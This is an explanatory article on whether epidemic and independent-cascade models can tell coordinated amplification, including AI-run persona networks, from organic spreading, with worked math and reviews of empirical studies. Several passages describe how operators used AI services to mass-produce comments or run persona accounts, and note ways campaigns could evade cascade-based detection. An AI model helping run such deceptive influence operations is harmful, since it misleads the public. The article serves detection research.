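# Can epidemic and independent-cascade models tell AI-driven coordinated amplification from organic spreading?

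## Organic spreading, coordinated amplification and the question of telling them apart

Information diffusion is the spread of a message through a group of people. Social media platforms store who posted what and when, and researchers use this partial record to model how posts spread. Many of the models come from epidemiology. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered), a post spreads much as measles does. A person catches it from a contact, passes it on for a while and then stops. The related independent-cascade model runs on a network, where each newly active user gets one chance to activate each neighbour. In their usual form, both models assume that a post moves from person to person along social links.

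A political consultancy may run several hundred fake accounts that repost and praise its client, and a language model can now write everything those accounts post. Platforms and researchers want to distinguish this coordinated amplification from organic spreading, and epidemic and independent-cascade models may offer a way. If organic posts spread roughly as the models predict and amplified posts do not, a poor fit would be a warning sign of coordination.

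### How one post travels

Suppose Ana, a nurse with 200 followers, posts a photograph of a flooded hospital ward. Ben follows Ana and reposts it. Dina does not know Ana, but she follows Ben and reposts it from him. The three accounts belong to the follower graph, the network in which each account is a point and an arrow joins two accounts if one follows the other. The reposts form a cascade, the tree of reposts that grows from one original post. This cascade has Ana at its root, a depth of two steps and three accounts in all.

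Ben and Dina take part in social spreading, in which a user passes on content from an account they are linked to. Next, the platform's recommender, the software that picks what each user sees, shows the photograph to Emil and ten thousand other strangers, and Emil reposts it. This is broadcast, in which content spreads from one source straight to many people, as it does from a newspaper's front page. A week later Ana writes a new post about the repairs and links back to her photograph. This is self-promotion, in which an account reposts or links to its own earlier posts.

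Pei, Muchnik and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring the complex pattern of information spreading in online blog communities*, studied about 3.5 million posts on LiveJournal, a blogging platform where users keep lists of friends. Each post linked to an earlier LiveJournal post, and the researchers compared these links with the friend lists. They counted links between friends as social spreading, links to the writer's own earlier posts as self-promotion, and all other links as broadcast. Little more than a quarter of the links ran between friends. The broadcast category includes links that came from search, promotion and the site's recommender, but also links between members of group blogs, who may read and cite each other all the time without being listed as friends. The social category is also uncertain, since a friend may have found the post by searching.

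On Twitter, researchers also have to infer the tree. Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, point out that the free data feed identified the original author and each person who reposted, but not whose post or repost each person had seen. Ben and Dina would both appear to have reposted directly from Ana.

These labels describe the route a post took, not why anyone passed it on. Organic spreading, in which users act on their own initiative and without a hidden common plan, can take any of these routes, and so can a campaign. For example, an operator might write a post from one account and repost it from fifty others. This is self-promotion, but the data contain fifty-one different users. If the fifty follow the first, a researcher who sorts links as Pei and colleagues did would classify every repost as social spreading.

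### Coordinated, automated, inauthentic

That operator is carrying out coordinated amplification, in which several accounts follow a common plan to make content look more popular or reach further. Looking popular helps content reach further, because recommenders tend to promote whatever already draws a reaction. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic method as inflating how often a message appears and how many likes, comments and reposts it collects until the platform's algorithms make it more visible. When this works, most people who see the message have no link to the accounts that pushed it.

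Discussions of such campaigns often conflate three properties. Accounts are coordinated if they act together to a plan, automated if software operates them, and inauthentic if they misrepresent who is behind them. Cinelli and colleagues treat coordination as separate from the other two, and cite earlier work that found little or no correlation between coordinated and automated accounts. Several thousand fans of a singer who agree to repost a new single at noon on Friday are coordinated, but they are real people posting openly as themselves. Someone who runs one fake account to provoke a local politician is inauthentic but not coordinated. A weather service account that posts the forecast every hour is automated, but neither coordinated nor inauthentic.

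Harm is a separate property from coordination and automation. Trolls who gang up on a journalist are as coordinated as the fans and no more automated. The fans are an awkward case for any detector because they fit the definition of coordinated amplification above, yet hardly anybody wants a platform to remove them for it.

Researchers also cannot observe a plan from outside. They observe similarity, so the working definition of coordination in this literature is an "unexpected, suspicious, or exceptional similarity" between accounts, for instance two accounts that keep reposting the same posts. Fans would easily meet that definition, and people with no plan may meet it too. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, note that viral trends, memes and hashtags regularly lead users to act alike without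 explicit coordination. In their data on the 2019 United Kingdom general election, they call the similar accounts coordinated but do not call them inauthentic, because the data do not show whether an account is authentic.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, polices behaviour that is both coordinated and inauthentic. Its policy page *Inauthentic behaviour* defines inauthentic behaviour as deception by a network of accounts, Pages or Groups that the same person or people control. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a particularly sophisticated form, in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. The change log on the American edition of the page, *Inauthentic Behavior*, shows that earlier versions applied that term only to operators who relied on fake accounts and aimed primarily to manipulate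 public debate. Earlier versions also banned deceiving people about the popularity of content. The current list of forbidden deceptions covers identity, origin and the evasion of enforcement, but no longer popularity.

Meta's category of coordinated inauthentic behaviour therefore only partly overlaps with coordinated amplification. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network that built a fictitious think tank, with invented analysts who had AI-generated faces, but only about 200 accounts followed its Pages. This was coordinated inauthentic behaviour with almost no amplification. A cascade alone can never prove such behaviour, because the offence rests on false identity. The cascade tree holds accounts, times and perhaps links, but it doesn't show whether a claimed account holder such as "Ani, 25, Berlin" exists. Meta's investigators also work from technical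 indicators, which outsiders mostly lack.

### A network of AI-run accounts

An AI persona is an account whose posts a language model writes in a fixed character, often one of many under one operator. Schroeder and colleagues use "AI swarm" for a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and coordinate with minimal human oversight. AI personas already operate on large platforms. In the first half of 2026, Meta removed a network based in Israel of 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. About 32,500 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and about 248,000 followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. Meta judged the network to be an influence-for-hire business, probably with several clients. It targeted audiences in eight countries and set up brands to criticise candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections.

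The operators divided the work between main accounts and clusters of automated fake accounts, an arrangement they called "Mother-Child". The main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists. Software connected the fake accounts to a commercial AI service, which mass-produced comments to suit whatever the main accounts had just posted. The comments were meant to raise engagement and so extend the main accounts' reach. The operators spent only around $100 on advertising, so they evidently did not buy their audience through Meta's ad system. Meta did not publish how much reach the comments added or how many of the 248,000 followers were real people, so the case establishes that AI-run amplification exists on these platforms but not what effect it has.

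It also exposes a difficulty in finding such networks with a model of reposts. The commenting accounts may not appear in the repost tree of a main account's post, because a comment is not a repost. If the tactic works, many unconnected people come across the post in their feeds and repost it, so its tree looks like that of a popular post.

Other operators do use AI accounts to share posts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation with more than 100 accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook, each with its own political persona. The operator used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write replies and to decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users. None of their content went viral, but the operator was seeking long-term engagement rather than virality.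 Such a campaign could place only a few accounts in each repost cascade, leaving a model very little coordinated activity to fit.

### The question in three parts

Can a spreading model tell networks like these from ordinary users? That breaks down into three questions:

1. Does the model fit organic spreading?
2. Does it fit coordinated spreading differently?
3. Is the difference large enough to flag accounts without flagging many innocent ones?

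Fitting a model here means choosing its parameters, such as the chance that a follower reposts what they see, so that the cascades it generates resemble the real ones in size, depth or timing. Misfit is the difference that remains with the best parameters.

It is tempting to skip the question about organic spreading. One takes a known campaign, finds that the SIR model describes it badly, and concludes that the bad fit gives the campaign away. But suppose the model fits organic posts just as badly. Write $C$ for a coordinated post, $O$ for an organic one and $M$ for the event that the model misfits. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a misfitting post is coordinated:

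$$\frac{P(C \mid M)}{P(O \mid M)} = \frac{P(M \mid C)}{P(M \mid O)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(O)}$$

If the model fails on 90% of coordinated posts and 90% of organic posts, the first fraction on the right equals 1, and the misfit leaves the odds unchanged. If it fails on 90% of coordinated posts but only 10% of organic ones, the misfit multiplies the odds by nine. Pei and colleagues found that SIR simulations failed to reproduce even the friend-to-friend spreading on LiveJournal, in data they had not selected for containing campaigns.

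A model could help tell the two kinds of spreading apart if it fitted both well but with different parameters, or fitted both badly but with different errors. For example, posts that a coordinated network pushes and nobody else picks up might have a lower reproduction number, which is the average number of further reposts that one repost causes. In either case, researchers would have to measure both kinds of spreading and compare them.

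Testing whether a model can tell coordinated amplification from organic spreading requires posts whose origin researchers already know. Many of the known campaigns come from platform takedowns. Di Marco and colleagues, for instance, use accounts that a platform had identified as part of state-backed operations, along with control accounts that used the same hashtags in the same period. Such data include only detected campaigns, and undetected ones may well spread differently. The controls matter at least as much, because a fair test has to include organic users when they behave most like a campaign. Schroeder and colleagues warn that genuine grassroots coordination often comes in bursts, and that attackers could train AI accounts to imitate its statistical patterns.

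Even a real difference may be too small to act on, because coordinated accounts are rare. Meta (2026) estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth, and not all of those necessarily belonged to coordinated networks. Suppose a pool of one million accounts contained the 1,259 accounts of the Israeli network and the rest were innocent. A detector that caught the whole network and wrongly flagged 1% of the other accounts would flag about 10,000 innocent ones, so roughly nine flags in ten would be mistakes. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 800 before even half of the flagged accounts belonged to the network. Investigators who use the flags only to decide where to look first could tolerate the higher rate, but a platform that suspended accounts automatically could not.

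## How SIR and independent-cascade models produce a cascade

Whether a model misfits a cascade depends on which cascades it can generate. Marketing researchers first studied the independent-cascade model, but on a network it shares a mechanism with the SIR model. That mechanism produces chains of friends passing on a post, and it can also produce a broadcast from a popular account.

### The SIR equations

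Newman (2002), in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, credits the simplest SIR model to Lowell Reed and Wade Hampton Frost, who formulated it in the 1920s but never published it. The model divides a population of $N$ people into $S$ susceptible, $I$ infected and $R$ recovered, and infected people meet others at random.

For a post, the population is the accounts on a platform. *Information is not a Virus, and Other Consequences of Human Cognitive Limits* (Lerman, 2016) describes and then criticises an analogy in which an account becomes infected by sharing the post, which exposes its followers. Susceptible accounts are those that have not shared it, including any that saw it and scrolled past. Recovery is the loosest part of the analogy, because an account does not literally recover from sharing a post. But the repost moves down other people's feeds until hardly anyone sees it,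 and from then on the account has stopped spreading the post.

Three equations describe how the groups change over time:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

The term $\beta SI/N$ is the number of new reposts per hour. Each of the $I$ fresh reposts makes $\beta$ contacts per hour, and a share $S/N$ of those contacts reach accounts that have not reposted yet. The term $\gamma I$ is the number of reposts that go stale per hour, so a repost stays fresh for $1/\gamma$ hours on average.

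Suppose a repost stays fresh for two hours ($\gamma = 0.5$) and, while almost nobody has shared the post yet, draws one new repost an hour ($\beta = 1$). It then causes two further reposts before it goes stale. This ratio, $\beta/\gamma$, is the reproduction number, usually written $R_0$. At the start $S$ is nearly equal to $N$, and the second equation shrinks to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx (\beta - \gamma) I, \qquad \text{so} \qquad I(t) \approx I(0)\, e^{(\beta - \gamma)t}$$

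With these numbers, the count of fresh reposts doubles about every 83 minutes. If each repost drew only one new repost every four hours ($\beta = 0.25$), the reproduction number $R_0$ would be 0.5 and the count would shrink from the start. The dividing line between growth and decline is $R_0 = 1$. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2015) gives the general result that an outbreak can reach more than a negligible share of a very large population only above this threshold.

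Growth above the threshold cannot last because each new repost leaves one fewer susceptible account. The number of new reposts rises only while $S/N$ is greater than $\gamma/\beta$, so with a reproduction number of 2 it peaks when half the population has shared the post. The cumulative share of the population that has reposted follows an S-shaped curve and levels off at the value $r$ that solves $r = 1 - e^{-R_0 r}$. This is about 80% for a reproduction number of 2 and about 18% for 1.1. Even 18% is far more than nearly any post reaches in the data Lerman reviews.

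These equations assume a fully mixed population, in which an infected person is equally likely to infect anyone else. They include no follower graph, so Ana's photograph of the flooded ward could pass straight to Emil, who follows nobody involved. They also give only totals over time, such as how many accounts have reposted by three o'clock, and not who reposted from whom. To get a cascade, a modeller has to replace random mixing with a network, as Newman does, and let the infection travel only along its links.

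### The independent-cascade model

Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, start from a network and define the process step by step:

1. Pick a set of accounts that are active at the start. All others are inactive. For a single post, the starting set is just the author.
2. When an account $v$ first becomes active, it gets one chance to activate each neighbour $w$ that is still inactive. On a follower graph the neighbours are $v$'s followers. The attempt succeeds with probability $p_{v,w}$, whatever has happened before.
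3. If the attempt succeeds, $w$ becomes active in the next step. If it fails, $v$ never tries $w$ again.
4. The process ends when a step activates nobody new.

Kempe and colleagues credit earlier work by the marketing researchers Jacob Goldenberg, Barak Libai and Eitan Muller, who had a somewhat different process in mind. In *Using Complex Systems Analysis to Advance Marketing Theory Development* (Goldenberg, Libai and Muller, 2001), they simulated 1,000 consumers deciding whether to buy a new product. In each period, a consumer who had not yet bought it did so with probability

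$$1 - (1-p)(1-q)^{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of people who have already bought the product, $q$ is the chance that any one of them persuades the consumer, and $p$ is the chance that advertising or the mass media does. Earlier buyers kept persuading in every period, and any consumer could influence any other. Kempe and colleagues put the process on a network, gave each adopter one chance to persuade each neighbor, and left out advertising. The version that spread into network research therefore lacks the one part that might have represented a campaign, in which a hidden operator pushes a post from outside.

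A planner can still choose who starts an independent cascade. Kempe and colleagues asked which people a company should give free samples to so that word of mouth spreads the product furthest. Their method adds people to the starting set one at a time, always choosing whoever increases the expected spread most, and they proved that it achieves at least about 63% of the best possible spread. They tested it on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. When each link had a 1% chance of success, each chosen person activated about three others on average. At 10%, one well-chosen person activated almost a quarter of the network, and adding more well-connected people achieved almost nothing because the first cascade had usually reached them already.

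An operator who posts the same message from fifty accounts at the same moment has chosen a starting set of fifty. The model can start from any set of accounts, so this coordinated posting is consistent with it. Any misfit would have to come from how the message spreads afterwards.

### SIR on a network is the same process

Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Epidemics*, define an SIR model in which the disease passes only along links and each infected person stays infectious for a fixed number of steps, infecting each susceptible neighbour with probability $p$ at each step. If a post spreads this way and the number of steps is one, an infected account has one chance to infect each susceptible follower, then recovers and never spreads the post again. This is the independent-cascade model with the same $p$ on every link. Inactive accounts are susceptible, newly active accounts are infected, and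 accounts that became active in earlier steps are recovered.

Both works analyse the process by flipping one coin for every link in the network before the cascade starts and keeping only the links whose coins come up as successes. Since $v$ has only one chance to activate $w$, it makes no difference whether the coin is flipped when $v$ becomes active or flipped earlier and kept hidden until then. An account ends up in the cascade if and only if a path of successful links leads to it from the starting set.

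The two models still match when infections last longer, as long as every account stays infectious for the same length of time. An account that stays infectious for three steps gets three tries at each follower, and at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^3$. An independent-cascade model with that larger probability gives each possible final set of accounts the same probability as the SIR model does, though the timing of the spread differs. Newman replaced infections of varying length with a single average probability per link. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* showed that when infectious periods vary, no single probability per link makes the two models equivalent.

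Ben's repost, for instance, may sink down his followers' feeds within a minute or stay at the top all evening, so his followers will tend to repost together or not at all. Flipping a separate coin for each follower, using the average probability, still gives the right expected number of reposts from Ben, but it understates how much that number varies from one post to the next. A few long-lived reposts will produce bursts that this simple model makes look too unlikely to be chance, and anyone who looks for campaigns in bursts of reposts has to allow for this.

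### A small author and a popular one

Suppose every account has 100 followers, no two follower lists overlap, and a follower reposts with probability 0.005. Each repost then causes $100 \times 0.005 = 0.5$ further reposts on average, so the reproduction number is 0.5. The author's post draws half a repost, those reposts draw a quarter, and so on. Counting the author, the expected cascade is

$$1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.5} = 2 \text{ accounts}$$

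Most posts fall short of even that. The chance that none of the 100 followers reposts is $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%.

Now give the author 10,000 followers and leave everyone else with 100. The author's own followers supply 50 reposts on average, and each of these starts a small cascade with the same reproduction number as before. Newman's formula for the average size of an outbreak has this form, with $m$ for the expected number of direct reposts:

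$$1 + \frac{m}{1 - R_0} = 1 + \frac{50}{1 - 0.5} = 101 \text{ accounts}$$

Of the 100 expected reposts, 50 are made directly from the author's post, 25 are two steps away and the rest are further out. The total is this high because the author has a large audience, even though each later repost is below the threshold, leading to fewer than one further repost on average. Epidemic and independent-cascade models can therefore produce a broadcast if the people it reaches follow the broadcaster, so a wide, shallow cascade does not by itself show that the models fit badly.

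The same average size can also arise from a long chain. If the author still has 100 followers but the repost probability rises to 0.0099, the reproduction number is 0.99 and the expected cascade is 100 accounts, but on average only about one of them reposted directly from the author. Cascade sizes also vary more. More than a third of these posts get no repost, and a few cascades grow to thousands of accounts, whereas the popular author's cascades mostly fall between about 60 and 140. A researcher can easily separate the two cases with the repost tree, but not with the average size alone.

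A campaign can also produce the popular author's numbers. Suppose an obscure author has 100 followers, and an operator controls 50 of them and instructs them to repost. Each of the 50 has 100 ordinary followers. The expected cascade is $1 + 50 + 50 = 101$ accounts, with half of the reposts coming directly from the author, so the tree has the same shape on average. The author's low follower count is a clue to the campaign, because 50 of 100 followers would almost never repost if each did so with probability 0.005. But an operator who bought the author another 9,900 followers would remove that clue, and a fan club that agreed to repost a small singer's new single would produce the same high repost rate without any deception.

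The figure of 101 also depends on only the author being popular. If popular accounts sit among the reposters as well, the threshold itself moves. In Newman's network, where all contacts are mutual, a post takes off once the probability per link exceeds

$$T_c = \frac{\langle k \rangle}{\langle k(k-1) \rangle}$$

where $k$ is a person's number of contacts and the angle brackets mean an average over everyone. If everybody has 100 contacts, the threshold is about 0.01, and a post with probability 0.005 dies out. Let one person in a thousand have 10,000 contacts instead, and the threshold drops to about 0.001, so the same post can now take off. The drop is this large because, with mutual contacts, the person who reaches the most people is also the easiest to reach. On a platform where celebrities have millions of followers but follow few accounts themselves, it would be smaller.

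Overlapping audiences can end a cascade even when each case causes more than one new case on average. Easley and Kleinberg describe a network made of layers of two people, where each infected person infects each person in the next layer with probability 2/3. Each case causes 4/3 new cases on average, which is above the threshold of 1, yet the disease is certain to die out. The four links between one layer and the next all fail with probability 1/81, so the disease has at least that chance of stopping at every layer. Followers who mostly follow one another form a similar network. The threshold is exact for a tree of separate audiences but only a rough guide for other networks.

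### What the models assume

The independent-cascade model, and SIR on a network with one-step recovery, rest on four assumptions:

1. A post passes only along links, from an account to its followers.
2. Each account acts once. It reposts at most one time and has one chance at each follower.
3. Each exposure counts independently of the others.
4. Nothing enters after the start. Every repost descends from the starting set.

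The fully mixed SIR equations don't require links between accounts, and they let an account keep spreading the post until it recovers. But no account can catch the post twice, and because nothing enters from outside, if $I$ is ever zero, it stays zero.

Independence means that if $k$ of the accounts Dina follows repost the photograph, and each exposure leads her to repost it with probability $p$, she reposts it with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 0.005$, one exposure gives 0.5%, ten give about 5% and fifty give about 22%. Each extra exposure adds a little less than the last, and fifty reposts from one operator's accounts raise the probability exactly as much as fifty from Dina's friends.

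People may well behave differently. Dina might ignore four reposts and join in at the fifth, once the photograph looks like something everyone is sharing. Kempe and colleagues also describe a linear threshold model, in which an account acts once a large enough weighted share of its neighbours has acted, and a general cascade model, in which a neighbour's chance of success can depend on who has already tried and failed. In both, behaviour still spreads only along links. None of these models can represent the classic campaign method of inflating likes and comments, because they include neither a count of likes nor a recommender.

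How much the model's assumptions restrict it depends on how freely the probabilities can be chosen. With a single $p$ for all links, the model makes sharp predictions, such as the near-impossibility of 50 reposts from 100 followers. With a separate $p_{v,w}$ for every link, a modeller can set the probabilities on the links from an author to fifty controlled accounts to 1, and the campaign fits perfectly. Whether a cascade fits therefore depends on both the model and the freedom its user has in fitting it. A very flexible version will fit both campaigns and ordinary posts, as long as they travel along links.

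Reposts that break the models' rules on links and repetition have probability zero, whatever transmission probabilities the modeller chooses. When Ana promotes her own photograph by linking back to it, for example, she is already active and can't be activated again, and the network has no link from Ana to herself. The SIS (susceptible-infected-susceptible) model, which epidemiologists use for diseases that people can catch repeatedly, would let Ana catch the photograph again from Ben but not from herself. To include self-promotion, a modeller would have to add a link from each account to its own later self.

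Spread between unlinked accounts also has probability zero. An account can become active only if someone it follows became active in the step before. Emil doesn't follow Ana, Ben or Dina, so the model cannot produce his repost at any value of $p$. Following someone who follows Ana would not change this unless that person reposted first.

The probability of a cascade is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so one impossible repost among ten thousand gives the whole cascade a probability of zero. Maximum-likelihood fitting picks the parameters under which the observed data are most probable, so it cannot select a value of $p$ when every value gives zero. Reposts like Emil's can come from a recommender or from an operator whose accounts follow nobody, though an operator can easily avoid them by having its accounts follow one another. Researchers who want to fit such cascades have to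 discard the impossible reposts or add a background rate at which posts appear without a visible parent.

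## Where real spreading departs from the models: broadcast and self-promotion

Nearly three-quarters of the citations in the LiveJournal data broke the models' rules on links and repetition. Pei and colleagues collected about 56 million posts from a 21-month period, along with the friend lists of 9.6 million users. They found 3.46 million posts that linked to an earlier LiveJournal post. Of the citations, 42.1% were broadcast, 31.1% were self-promotion, and 26.8% were social spreading between listed friends.

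The 42.1% is a remainder that includes citations between members of the same group blog, so it doesn't measure mass audiences. Pei and colleagues think these group blogs help explain why social spreading was so much rarer on LiveJournal than on Twitter, for which they cite an estimate of more than 70%. The researchers followed only links between LiveJournal posts, so they also missed anything that reached a blogger from a newspaper or another website.

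Self-promotion is easier to interpret. Of the 315,937 users who took part in the spreading, only 53,835 (about 17%) ever cited themselves, and they produced 31% of the citations. A blogger who links each instalment of a travel diary to the one before builds a tree that grows a step deeper with every post. The deepest self-promotion tree on LiveJournal had 85 steps but only one person in it, and without the account names it would look like a post that dozens of people had passed along.

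Most users also kept to one kind of citation, which Pei and colleagues found shocking. This is partly because a user who cited a single post in 21 months necessarily scores 100% on one kind and zero on the others, and activity was so uneven that many users cited only a few posts. But the most active self-promoters and broadcasters made far more citations than the most active social spreaders, and the researchers suspect that robots were reposting their own output or gathering other people's popular posts. LiveJournal is therefore not a clean sample of organic spreading.

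### The SIR test on LiveJournal

The SIR model still failed when Pei and colleagues tested it without broadcast and self-promotion. They kept only the citations between friends, merged each user's posts into one point and counted only the first time a user cited a given post. This gave the model its best chance by removing the citations that cannot occur in it.

They then ran 100 simulated outbreaks from each user who had started a real cascade. A simulated user had one chance to infect each friend and then recovered, as in the independent-cascade model. They set each user's infection probability to the share of that user's friends who had reposted from them in the real cascades, averaged over the cascades in which the user took part.

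About 90% of the real cascades stopped after one generation, meaning that the author's friends reposted but nobody reposted from them. Nearly half of the simulated cascades went further. Cascades that went past one generation contained about 60% of the simulated reposts but less than 20% of the real ones. The simulations also produced too many medium-sized cascades and too few of the smallest and the very largest.

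The deleted citations may have contributed to the misfit, since a broadcast elsewhere in the same tree might have influenced a friend's repost. Pei and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 231,333 trees that had contained only social spreading from the start. The misfit remained, so broadcast and self-promotion cannot be its only cause. It also remained when they gave each link, rather than each user, its own infection probability. They concluded that friends pass on posts by a different mechanism from the one in the model.

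The set-up leaves some doubt about that conclusion. For each starting user, the researchers averaged size and depth over the 100 runs, then compared these averages with single real cascades. Suppose an author's posts get one repost nine times in ten and twenty reposts the tenth time. The average is about three, which none of the posts ever gets. Averaging therefore yields too many medium cascades and too few small and large ones, the pattern the researchers found, even if the model is exactly right.

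The infection rates are also probably too high, because they are calculated only from posts that entered a cascade. Suppose a blogger wrote 200 posts, and 2 of 50 friends reposted one of them while nobody reposted the rest. The method assigns this blogger a rate of 4%, although the rate over all 200 posts is 0.02%. In a simulation, the 4% applies whenever the blogger reposts someone else's post, so simulated cascades would continue past the first generation too often. The LiveJournal test shows that this version of the SIR model fails, but it is weaker evidence that every version would.

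### Citations without anything spreading

Blog citations may not trace the spread of information. In *A data-driven analysis to question epidemic models for citation cascades*, Salah Brahim, Tabourier and Le Grand (2018) studied five months of posts from popular French-speaking blogs in 2010. They discarded self-citations and links to posts outside their data, which left 20,885 citations and 10,667 cascades. They then read 50 cascades, chosen at random from the largest, to see whether the posts in each one shared a topic.

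Linked posts were often about different topics. In one cascade about a "No-Sarkozy Day", a protest against the French president, a blogger cited an earlier post only because its writer was a prominent woman blogger, and the posts that followed discussed a sexist advertisement. Topics changed more along chains than in stars, where many posts cite the same one. The posts also referred often to the mass media, so the bloggers had evidently found much of their material outside the blog network.

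Salah Brahim and colleagues then built a model in which nothing spreads. Whenever blog A had cited blog B, the model replaced the cited post with a random earlier post from B, chosen so that the delays between posts and citations matched the real ones. This shuffling destroys any message that might have passed down a cascade, yet the resulting cascades had nearly the same distribution of sizes and depths as the real ones. A good fit between an SIR model and cascade sizes therefore doesn't show that anything spread from person to person.

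The shuffled model did produce too few stars, and the researchers suggest that stars may be a mark of citations that depend on one another. Stars might therefore help find coordination, but that coordination need not be deceptive. The researchers' examples of cascades with a single shared topic include games that bloggers organised among themselves, such as one for sweet recipes with olive oil. The players had openly agreed to act together for fun, much like the singer's fans who repost a single at noon.

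### Why repeated exposure adds little

Stories on Digg, a site where users voted for news stories, spread much less widely than simulated independent cascades that pass the epidemic threshold. Digg users could follow one another and see which stories their contacts had voted for. On this follower graph, the simulated cascades reach a sizeable share of the network, such as 10% or 20%. Lerman reports that only the news of Michael Jackson's death reached about 5% of active users, the runner-up reached under 2%, and the vast majority of front-page stories reached less than 0.1%. Their reach was this small even though Digg broadcast any story with enough votes on a front page that everybody could see.

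The independence assumption may be one reason real outbreaks are smaller than the models predict. In the model, each additional contact who shares a story gives a user another equal chance of sharing it. On Digg and Twitter, the first few exposures raised the chance that a user would respond, but additional ones appeared to lower it. Lerman, Greg Ver Steeg and Rumi Ghosh reran the Digg simulation with a rule that made users permanently immune to a story if they did not vote for it at first exposure. The simulated outbreaks shrank by a factor of about ten, to roughly the size of the real ones.

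This rule explains the small outbreaks, but Lerman argues that individual users do not follow it. The apparent drop in reposting at high exposure counts comes from mixing two groups. People who follow few accounts have short feeds and notice most of what arrives, while people who follow many accounts miss most of it. Only the second group can have dozens of contacts sharing the same story, so the average at high exposure counts covers only them, and it falls. Within each group, the chance of reposting rises with every exposure.

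On this account, attention limits spreading. In an experiment with lists of 100 items, those at the top received three to five times as many recommendations as those in the lower part, purely because of their position. On Twitter at the time, each new retweet put the message back at the top of a follower's feed, while on Digg the story stayed where it was and the vote count beside it went up. A model that includes these differences and gives each exposure a separate chance predicted well which users would respond in the next half-minute. These results fit the independent-cascade model's assumption of independent chances, but not its fixed probability per link.

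A campaign's reach depends heavily on how the platform displays repeated shares. If fifty accounts reposted one message over an afternoon, a Twitter user who followed them would have had fifty chances to see it at the top of the feed. Fifty votes on Digg would have shown a follower one entry with a higher vote count, and might have pushed the story to the front page, where real strangers could vote for it. The plain independent-cascade model treats both cases alike. It also does not account for how much a reader can take in, and AI agents may respond to repeated exposure differently from people.

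### Measuring the shape of a cascade

The size of a cascade says little about how it grew, so researchers needed a number for its shape. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, proposed the average distance between all pairs of accounts in the repost tree. For a tree with $n$ accounts, where $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps on the shortest path between accounts $i$ and $j$, structural virality is

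$$v = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} d_{ij}$$

If 99 accounts all repost directly from the author, the repost tree is a star of 100 accounts. The author is one step from each reposter, and any two reposters are two steps apart. That gives 99 pairs at distance one and 4,851 at distance two, for an average distance of 1.98. If each account instead reposts from the one before, the tree is a chain, and the average distance for $n$ accounts is $(n+1)/3$, or about 33.7 here. The average stays below 2 for a star of any size but grows with the length of a chain.

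The measure doesn't depend on where the cascade began. *Go viral or go broadcast?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that different cascades can therefore get the same score. Suppose an unknown account posts a picture, a celebrity reposts it, and 98 of the celebrity's followers repost it from there. This tree is a star with a value of 1.98, the same as if the celebrity had written the post. Someone looking for campaigns would want to know which of the two had happened. The paper proposes a score that measures distances only from each account down to those that reposted from it, directly or through others. That score is 2.99 when the unknown account posts first and 1 when the celebrity does.

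### A simple model that nearly fits Twitter

The best evidence in favour of epidemic models comes from the same work on Twitter. Goel and colleagues took all tweets over 12 months from July 2011 that linked to popular news, video, picture and petition sites, and traced about a billion cascades. They inferred who had reposted from whom, and estimated that they were right about 95% of the time. The average cascade contained 1.3 accounts, and about 99% of the posts came from the person who introduced an item or that person's direct followers. Only about one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 accounts.

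Those large cascades ranged from almost pure stars to branching trees with a structural virality of 34. The typical one was close to a star, so popular posts had mostly spread through one big broadcast. Even among pictures and videos with 10,000 reposts or more, the median structural virality was below 3. Petitions had medians between 7 and 8, perhaps because few accounts with huge audiences promoted them. Size had little correlation with structural virality, at 0.2 for news and close to zero for the other types.

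Goel and colleagues use "broadcast" differently from Pei and colleagues' LiveJournal study. When a celebrity's followers repost the celebrity's message, Pei and colleagues would count it as social spreading because the accounts are linked, while Goel and colleagues call it a broadcast because one account reached them all. Epidemic models can easily produce broadcasts in this second sense on a network with a few very popular accounts.

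Goel and colleagues simulated SIR cascades with one-step recovery on networks of 25 million accounts, with about a billion runs for each setting. When everyone in the network had roughly the same number of contacts and every post had the same chance of spreading, cascade sizes clustered around the average, unlike the real mixture of many tiny cascades and a few huge ones. Giving each post its own infectiousness produced some huge cascades, but only through many generations, so size and structural virality rose together, which they hardly did on Twitter.

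The version that worked again gave all posts the same infectiousness but changed the network, so that follower counts ranged from ten to a million. With a reproduction number of about 0.5, as in the example of the small author and the popular one, it roughly matched the share of cascades that became large, their average structural virality of 5 and the weak link between size and shape. The fit for large cascades is looser than it sounds, because Goel and colleagues compare the simulated rate with an observed rate of about one in a thousand, four times the rate they give elsewhere in the same paper.

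Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) independently repeated the experiment on networks of a million accounts with *T-RECS*, a software package for simulating recommender systems, and the same settings again looked right. However, they found an average structural virality of 3.7 and wrongly gave that as the original experiment's figure too. The difference from the original 5 may be noise, because they ran only about 2.1 million simulations across 25 settings. If one in a thousand becomes a large cascade, the best-fitting setting produced fewer than a hundred of them.

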